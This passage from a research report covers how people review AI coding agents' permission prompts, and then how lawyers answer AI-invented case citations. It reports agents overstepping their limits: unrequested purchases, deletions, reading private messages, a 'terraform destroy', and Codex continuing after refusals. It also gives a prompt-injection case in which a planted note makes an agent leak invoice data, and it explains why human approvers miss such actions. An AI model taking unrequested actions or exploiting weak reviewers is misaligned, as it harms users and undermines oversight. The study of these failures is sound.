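Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, matching their overall catch rate of 13.6%, but they caught only six. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too, so a person is a weaker backup than the overall rate suggests.

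Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not be the reason for the drop, because each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reach 50 prompts may click faster than most. Fatigue also can't explain most of the approvals, since five in six testers approved the command even early on. Shorter sessions would therefore not have made them good reviewers.

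The 5% refusal rate for dangerous commands late in a session is close to the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work, where nearly all prompts are harmless. Anthropic does not report how often its testers refused harmless commands. If they did so about 3% of the time, they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session than a safe one.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the result applies to real work. The testers did not know the code, had no data of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A person looking at a command that would delete their own company's database has more reason to stop, although Alexey Grigorev did not stop `terraform destroy` even with real stakes. Other features of the test may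 have made people more likely to stop than they would be at work. People often behave more carefully when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the bare identifier in the PocketOS request.

The lack of stakes put the testers, but not the classifier, at a disadvantage, so the experiment probably exaggerates the gap between them. Even so, to match the classifier, real users would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. The experiment also cannot show how people behave after a scare, because it planted only one command. Some testers might have become more careful, as Grigorev did, if they had learned what they had approved.

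### Seven unrequested actions in a simulated day

People outside the software industry stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, all living in the United States, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and the follow-up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, and seven were overreach. Yan preregistered the study and compared three arrangements:

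- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automatic screening.** A language model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant.
- **Rules written in advance.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

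| | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic screening | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve every action let 94.1% of the necessary ones run, so they were not just refusing everything. The 53.9% also measures human judgment, because the screening model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants to decide.

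The rules did worst, which is surprising because rules are meant to settle decisions before anyone gets tired or rushed. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The rules also did 14.5 points worse than automatic screening, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the pattern was the same among the first 94 participants, who had been assigned at random.

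The 35 people in this group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 (81%) were "ask" rules that left the decision to the participant each time. Another 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 fell under "ask" rules, and participants approved 133 of them, or two-thirds. About 90% of the overreach that went ahead in this group therefore had a person's explicit approval.

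| Overreach action | Approved by people who reviewed every action | Approved by people whose own rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
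| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" received none, so the prompts went to people who were already less cautious. But this can't explain the whole difference. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 had chosen "ask", and 19 of them approved the purchase. Even if the other four had all forbidden spending, 54% of the group would have bought the pass, compared with 32% of those who reviewed every action. Writing the rules may have reassured people that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

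Choosing "ask" was reasonable because the categories were too broad to always allow or always forbid. Someone who forbids all spending can't get a ride to the airport, and someone who allows it all might end up with an unwanted lounge pass. Private information was an exception, because every action involving it that day was overreach and "never" would not have blocked anything useful. Still, 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for it, and they could not have known in advance what the assistant would try to read.

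Overreach in this study was also milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. For example, the assistant tried to call the airport without being asked, but many travellers would welcome that, so approving the call is hardly a mistake. Excluding that call, people who reviewed everything blocked 68% of the overreach. Some of the other approvals probably reflect personal preference too, since a traveller may want the insurance.

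Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. Their sense of control was therefore a poor guide to how much overreach they had let through, so a company that surveyed its staff about a permission system could easily be misled.

### What the prompt shows

Sometimes even an attentive person can't judge an action from the approval request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the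 file.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one 12 requests to approve or deny. Six were harmless and six would have broken the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action, as in a conventional prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
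| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the volunteer received a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The statement did not label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the instructions.

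Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, which only rearranged them, lowered the number of forbidden requests approved from 39 to 29 out of 120. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the step may have had no effect. The study was small, with 20 people for each display, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. It is reasonable evidence for showing people the history of an action and their own instructions, but only suggestive evidence for showing a summary of the consequences.

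Refusals of harmless requests also rose with each display, which raises the possibility that fuller displays simply made people more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can separate suspicion from skill. It assumes that each request gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, which varies along a bell curve, and that dangerous requests have a curve of the same width centred higher up. The reviewer refuses whatever passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two centres:

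*d*′ = *z*(share of dangerous requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused),

where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. With the short description, volunteers refused 45% of forbidden requests and 8.3% of harmless ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.26. With the statement of consequences the shares were 75.8% and 14.2%, and *d*′ was about 1.77. The volunteers who saw more did refuse more readily, but they were also better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

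Decisions were better with the statement of consequences but took about twice as long as with the conventional short description. At the median speeds, answering 50 prompts would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. Few people would accept the delay for routine commands, though the extra time is worth spending before a deletion in production. The statement was also no better than the log when the problem depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each display.

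In the experiment, every statement was correct. A real system would have to work out the consequences itself, and the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test. If the monitor missed one, the person would read a confidently worded summary that left out the problem, and the researchers did not measure whether people notice such omissions. Even with a good display, approval protects only if the system runs the action it showed.

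### Why the results differ so widely

The three experiments differed in almost every respect that could affect a reviewer.

| | 1,053 testers | 113 supervisors of an assistant | 80 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or unwanted requests | One per session | 7 of 18 actions | 6 of 12 requests |
| Earlier prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | At most 17 | At most 11, plus two for practice |
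| What the person saw | A command | A plain-language description | Anything from a short description to a full history |
| Who reviewed | Paid professional testers | People outside the software industry | Unpaid volunteers |
| Share stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% with approval of every action | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |

Professional testers did worst, so a lack of technical skill is unlikely to explain the results. The material people had to read may matter more. Anyone can judge whether they want a $25 lounge pass, but even a programmer needs some effort to interpret a shell command. The shorter experiments also gave people little time to tire.

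The rarity of dangerous requests probably matters a great deal, because psychologists have found in many search tasks that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One reason, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, is that people searching airport baggage look at fewer objects in each image when threats are rare.

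Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become much more willing to answer that none is present (a shift in criterion, in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell targets from everything else (*d*′) does not consistently decline. The effect was not reliably smaller for radiologists and security officers than for novices. It was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. The largest effects came from small studies, which is a sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

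A Claude Code user gets a rough version of that trial-by-trial feedback, because nearly every approval is followed by nothing going wrong.

The volunteers' results allow a rough estimate of how much the rarity of dangerous requests could matter for permission prompts. Suppose the volunteers with the short description kept their *d*′ of 1.26 but, like Claude Code users, refused only 3% of harmless requests. Since *z*(3%) is −1.88, their *z*-score for dangerous requests would be −1.88 + 1.26 = −0.62, so they would refuse about 27% of them, down from 45%. That drop is more than half of the gap between 45% and the testers' 13.6%. Under the same assumptions, volunteers shown the statement of consequences would refuse about 46% of dangerous requests, down from 76%. The calculation mixes different people and tasks, so the exact figures mean little, but it is a reason not to expect a well-designed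 prompt to achieve a 76% catch rate in daily use.

Most research on rare targets concerns letters, luggage and medical images, but malicious email more closely resembles permission prompts. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had three groups sort email in which 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages were malicious. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* cites the experiment to explain why attackers have the advantage when attacks are infrequent.

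Dangerous requests would be less rare among those people review if they saw only the ones an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. If the dangerous share rose from one in a thousand to one in six, people should be more willing to refuse. Yan's study offers no direct support for this. Screening raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70%, and people blocked slightly less of it, a difference that could easily be chance. But overreach was common in both groups, so the study could not show what happens when a checker turns a very rare danger into a fairly common one.

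Planted tests are another option. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. Students were better at finding these real targets when the researchers mixed in another 50 displays with a known target and gave feedback after each one. Airports already project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff.

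However, when people searched for both T and O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the planted displays. This suggests that a company that plants only obvious `rm` commands among its permission prompts may not prepare its staff to catch a deletion request sent to a cloud provider. Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in earlier research, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search the same image has produced mixed results, which is a reason for caution about rules that add a second approver.

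### Deference to a machine's suggestion

A permission prompt presents an action the agent has already chosen. This invites automation bias, which can be strong even in experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

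| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten correct suggestions were enough to produce this effect, and a coding agent may issue hundreds of sensible commands before a bad one. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a smaller simulation with radiology residents, also found that training was strongly protective. If this carries over to agents, production changes should be approved by someone who knows the system well rather than by whoever happens to be running the agent.

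The comparison is limited because a radiologist has to produce a rating and can copy the machine's, while a person at a permission prompt only has to say yes or no. The experimenters also made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, which is far higher than the share of a current coding agent's commands that are dangerous.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when a suggestion is hard to check, and that explanations from the system do not consistently help and can even increase trust in a wrong answer. It is therefore doubtful that an approval prompt should include the agent's own justification. Claude's stated reason for running `terraform destroy` persuaded Grigorev. Hossain and colleagues tested a log and a statement of consequences that came from a separate record of what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account.

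Automation bias also leads people to miss problems that the system does not flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these omission errors and distinguishes them from commission errors, in which people follow bad advice. Someone who relies on permission prompts may come to assume that all is well when none appears, even though an "allow" rule may have let a harmful command through.

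### Which checkpoints get real attention

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands. They see a plan once, in prose, while they are still thinking about what they want, whereas requests to approve commands come in the middle of the work and often interrupt something else. None of the experiments above planted a dangerous step in a plan, so they did not test whether the extra attention users give to plans catches dangers.

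Refusing a command rules out only that command, whereas rejecting a plan can rule out the whole approach if the user says so. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach complied with the earlier refusals.

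Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In that group, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could pick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline said, "I'm not going to read anything."

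Nearly half of the practitioners said they read requests carefully, but 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Although the two groups differ, some of the practitioners probably check requests less carefully than they think.

People examine some requests more closely than others. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, and supporters of approval recommend much the same rule for deciding when to ask. It works when the wording of a request shows the danger. A practitioner who slows down at the word "delete" might have stopped the PocketOS request, which contained that word, but not `python3 setup.py`, which can delete just as much.

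Salerno and colleagues cite a study of 48 participants who preferred confirming intermediate steps of a task to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the later steps. In their own survey, 52.3% said they check the result after the agent has finished, which is too late to stop it from deleting a database.

Another approach is to limit the harm when people click without reading, as they often will. Permission prompts commonly offer an "always allow" button that covers every later use of a tool. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built prompts with narrower choices, such as allowing searches only inside the folder `/project/sales/`. If the agent later tries to search the whole home directory, a new prompt appears.

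Sixteen people each did three tasks with the design and three with ordinary prompts. Before the study, only three of them said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. With narrow choices, participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when the permission covered a whole tool. Earlier permissions then let 41.9% of the agent's calls run without a new prompt.

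These participants were far more willing to make lasting rules than Yan's, most of whom chose "ask", probably because Yan's participants had to decide about all spending before they had seen any purchases. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues saw a concrete request and could permit slightly more than that one request. Yan recommends something similar, such as a rule that allows messages to one recipient after the user has approved several.

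People should also take prompts more seriously if they see fewer of them, and only when the agent is about to go beyond familiar limits. But the 16-person study recorded which permissions people gave, not whether they refused when the agent went too far. Someone who clicks "always allow" to dismiss a prompt could do the same when the agent asks for access to the home directory.

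## Whether duties to verify and sanctions make lawyers check citations

Unlike a developer facing a permission prompt, a lawyer who signs a brief usually has days to check the text, knows the subject and risks a personal penalty for errors. If a duty to check and the threat of punishment can make people review AI output carefully, they should do so with lawyers.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 requires anyone who signs a filing in a US federal trial court, including people who represent themselves, to make a reasonable inquiry first. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explained that courts ask what was reasonable when the filing was signed. A lawyer's sincere trust in a chatbot is therefore no defence.

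Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour, which means they must not mislead it. This duty continues after filing. A lawyer who discovers a false citation should tell the court at once, as Elrod (2026) pointed out in the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*.

English lawyers have similar duties under their professional codes. Sharp (2025) wrote for the High Court in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty.

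*Ayinde* began when a man sued a London council for temporary housing. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during a review, although the statute uses the word "may". The council's solicitor wrote twice to say he could not find the cases. Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre that had hired her sent it.

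A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators. Sharp later found enough grounds to start contempt proceedings against Forey but decided not to, partly because a summary hearing could not easily settle the disputed facts. Nobody established where the cited cases came from. Forey denied using AI tools for her research, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it.

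Sharp wrote that public criticism alone will rarely be a sufficient response to fake material. English courts can make lawyers pay the costs they cause, refer them to a regulator, begin contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, involve the police.

### What the penalties have been

American penalties vary widely. In a Delaware case, federal judge Choe-Groves (2026) imposed none on a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, because he explained himself and understood how serious the lapse was. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer Heather Hersh had to pay $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She blamed free online case databases, so the judges searched the summaries there and found none of the quotations. Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had been forthcoming.

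In another Delaware decision, the sanctions depended on each lawyer's role. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited false authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was the local counsel, a lawyer admitted in that court who appears alongside colleagues from elsewhere. He had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

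Aycock was much harsher in *Withers*, a dispute over legal fees in which both sides had cited invented cases, six in all. She cancelled the trial, and in June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case, including both local counsel. She also barred two of them from the district's courts for two years, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026). That month the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers, Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports.

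Financial penalties have grown too. One judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000 in April 2025. By December, a court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents $59,500, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

These well-known cases give an exaggerated idea of the usual penalty. The fifty newest decisions in Charlotin's database in late January 2026 mostly had mild outcomes:

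| Outcome listed | Lawyers, including one prosecutor | People without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 5 | 16 |
| No penalty | 5 | 5 |
| Payment of a fine or costs | 2 | 3 |
| Order to explain, with the penalty undecided | 3 | 1 |
| Something else | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 28 |

The outcomes in the "something else" row range from an order to have staff read a court transcript to the dismissal of a claim. Some of the undecided cases may have ended badly for the lawyer, but only five of the fifty decisions had by then required anyone to pay.

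Courts often punish a lawyer's response to an error more heavily than the failure to check. The Oregon judge complained that the lawyer had not been "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic." Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) describes how the Eleventh Circuit struck parts of a brief, ordered its author to pay some of the other side's fees and referred him for possible discipline after he would not say where his false citations came from. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess once somebody finds an error, but less reason to check before filing, because they can expect leniency if they apologise.

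### Where the checks broke down

In several of these cases, more than one person could have caught the error before filing, but each relied on somebody else.

| Case | Who relied on whom | What nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* | The law centre relied on its barrister | Look up the barrister's cases |
| *Withers* | Local counsel on both sides relied on the lawyers who wrote the briefs, who relied on AI | Look up the cases; local counsel did not even read the briefs they signed |
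| *Leiske v. Kidd* | The signing partner relied on a junior lawyer and a paralegal | Confirm, after their review, that the cited cases supported the brief |

The law centre in *Ayinde* had never routinely checked its barristers' citations, because it had not occurred to anyone there that a barrister would cite a nonexistent case. In *Withers*, the local counsel did not know that their colleagues were using AI. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* quotes Aycock calling the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubber-stamp".

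*Leiske v. Kidd*, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows the limits of a formal policy. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger had adopted rules in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and condense the arguments. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

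The day after the other side reported false quotations, Rollo filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge noted in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026) that the corrected brief still cited a decision called *Perconti* for a principle about company managers' financial interests that the decision does not contain. This second failure is more telling than the first because Rollo already knew the citations were unreliable. Comparing the brief with the decisions would have exposed the remaining errors.

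In November 2026 Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. She spared the firm a penalty because she accepted its policy and training as exceptional circumstances. She also did not send Rollo to a course on AI ethics, since he had already completed several and led training himself. The firm's policy depended on an experienced lawyer reading the sources, and no one confirmed that this had happened before the brief went out. The case can't show that the policy was useless, because nobody counted the errors it prevented.

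Opposing lawyers can catch false citations, but they can also miss them. In a Pennsylvania case, the judge noticed false citations in a motion from the company IBSpot.com and waited for its opponent, Lifetime Well, to respond. Lifetime Well's lawyers pointed out only one invented quotation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The lawyer who filed the motion had relied on a junior colleague, whom she then fired. In *Withers*, the court found the fake cases, and all four lawyers said they first learned of them from its order.

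Judges' offices have made the same mistake. Two federal judges issued rulings with AI errors in 2025 and later withdrew them. Bloomberg Law reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticised both. A false citation in a ruling can do more harm than one in a brief, because the ruling decides the case and the parties see it only after it is issued.

### Rules that spell out the duty

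Some courts have responded by stating the duty more explicitly. Under a rule in force since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a filing in Florida's state courts represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) explains that the rule replaces differing local orders, some of which required people to disclose their use of AI. Florida courts may no longer impose such requirements of their own. Penalties for breaking the rule range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

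According to Demir, Texas has proposed a similar rule, and California's bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. The Texas proposal also covers holdings, so it would apply more clearly to a lawyer who misdescribes a real case. Florida's rule less clearly prohibits citing a case with the correct name, volume and page if the case does not support the argument.

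The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a rule that would have made signers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's text. Thirteen judges, professors and practising lawyers commented, and many thought the rule unnecessary because existing rules already required accuracy. The court agreed and posted a reminder on its website instead. The NY Daily Record (2026) made a similar point about Florida's rule, asking whether it shouldn't "go without saying" that lawyers cite real cases.

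For lawyers, this is a good argument. Existing rules already forbid what Hersh, Rollo and the four *Withers* lawyers did, and a person who signs one promise without checking can just as easily sign a second. People could come to approve the extra sentence from habit, as they do with permission prompts.

A new rule is easier to justify for people without a lawyer, who make up most of the recorded cases. They may never have heard of Rule 11, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) notes that they often don't know AI can invent cases. A plain sentence above the signature could tell them what to check when they need to know it. A link to a free case database would make it more helpful.

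Florida's wording also closes a gap in the Fifth Circuit's draft. A signer can honestly certify that they used no AI and still be wrong, as the local counsel in *Withers* might have been. Under Florida's rule, signers instead certify that the authorities are real and accurately cited, whatever tool produced them. The rule is stricter about authorities than about arguments, because signers promise that a document has good grounds only "to the best of" their knowledge, while their promise about authorities is unqualified.

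### Why the rising count cannot settle the matter

In February 2026, Elrod cited 239 American cases involving lawyers from Charlotin's database to argue that the problem was "getting worse—not better". By October the figure was 587. Penalties have not ended the problem, but they may have prevented some cases.

More lawyers were using AI over this period, and judges and opponents were looking harder for errors. Bloomberg Law reports that the largest awards are made when opponents ask the court to reimburse the time they spent on a faulty filing. The prospect of reimbursement gives opponents a reason to check every citation, so a penalty that deters some lawyers could still raise the number of recorded cases.

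The tools also changed. Liu and colleagues, whose comparison Demir cites, gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document. A lawyer who checked citations the same way every year could therefore have filed very different numbers of fake ones from one year to the next.

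A public reprimand or an embarrassing hearing isn't always enough to make a lawyer check citations. On 20 January 2026, Kathleen Wilson, one of the *Withers* lawyers, attended a hearing about her fake citations. In March she filed two documents with invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Hersh had already been sanctioned for reckless conduct in another case, and had then sworn that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. Repeat offenders are weak evidence of how often penalties work, because a lawyer who starts checking after a scare never appears in the database again.

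A simple calculation suggests that the chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. For a lawyer who thinks only about money, checking is worthwhile if

*q* × *F* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that an unchecked brief leads to a penalty, *F* is the cost of that penalty and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes three hours at $300 an hour, or $900. A $5,000 fine then justifies it only if *q* is above 18%. If the penalty is a two-year ban that costs the lawyer $100,000 in lost work, *q* needs to be only 0.9%. These figures are invented, and most lawyers also care about their clients and reputations. But they help to explain why Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

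Larger fines and a higher chance of detection have little effect on someone who thinks the citations have already been checked. The law centre in *Ayinde* trusted its barrister, and Rollo had assigned the work to two other people. The threat of a sanction can help only if it occurs to the signer to ask whether anyone has read the cases.

### A comparison that could measure the effect

Because courts adopted their rules at different times, researchers could run a better test. They could draw random samples of filings from before and after the change, both in courts that adopted a certification rule and in similar courts that did not, and look up the citations themselves. Counting published decisions that report false citations would not work, because a new rule may also make judges look harder for errors.

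The effect of the rule is the change in the first group minus the change in the second. Suppose that filings with a false citation rise from 20 to 26 per thousand in courts with the rule, and from 20 to 40 per thousand in courts without it. The estimated effect is

(26 − 20) − (40 − 20) = −14 per thousand.

If courts with and without the rule would otherwise have followed the same trend, the rule prevented about 14 bad filings per thousand, even though errors rose in the courts that adopted it. That assumption would fail if courts adopted the rule just after an unusual run of bad filings, which might have subsided anyway.

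A test of whether certification reduces errors could start in Florida, where a new statewide rule on AI replaced an existing requirement in some circuits and introduced one in others. Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit's *Admin Order 26-24* (2026), for example, withdrew a local order on AI after the statewide rule appeared. If certification works, errors should have fallen more in the circuits that had no local order. For other courts, the law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a list of AI orders with their effective dates.

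No published study appears to have made this comparison. One obstacle is the number of filings required. If 1% of filings contain a false citation and a rule halves that share, even a simple comparison of two groups needs about 4,700 filings in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also like to know how many of the filings involved AI. Brinsa describes a Stanford study that tried to detect AI-assisted text in 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts, which could help them estimate this.

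### What automatic citation checkers can do

Software could make such a study affordable, and could also give lawyers a check that does not depend on their attention. Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how well such software works. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 language-model descriptions of court holdings, most of them wrong. Five models then looked for the errors, with and without access to legal databases.

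The best system, GPT-5 with search, found 84.4% of the errors. It reliably caught nonexistent cases and citations that belonged to a different case. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

The result for misdescribed holdings is better than one might expect, since these are the errors that a simple database lookup can't find. But the system raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, a measure that combines the share of errors found (*R*) with the share of warnings that are correct (*P*), was 55.0%. Since

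F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

*P* comes to about 41%, so roughly six in ten warnings were wrong. That proportion would be higher in an ordinary brief, which has fewer errors. Somebody therefore has to check each warning by opening the case. Newer models probably do better, but GPT-5's results are the best available measurement.

Thorough checking also takes a lot of computation. GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and the briefs averaged about 23 excerpts, so a whole brief would take roughly 350 steps. That is still likely to be cheaper than a lawyer's time. Access to case law is a harder problem, because a checker that cannot search a subscription database may be unable to confirm that a real case exists. People without lawyers are the least likely to have such a subscription.

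Charlotin has built a checker called PelAIkan, so he has an interest in showing that such tools are useful. In one Kansas case, the court had not determined whether a brief contained invented material. PelAIkan found at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations in the brief.

Courts could run the simplest part of the check on every filing when it arrives. Looking up whether each case exists and matches its citation requires no legal judgment, and it would have flagged the fake cases in *Mata*, *Ayinde* and *Withers*. It would also raise the chance of detecting this kind of error to nearly 100%, which higher fines cannot do. Rollo's brief would have needed closer checking because its errors were in its statements about the cases.
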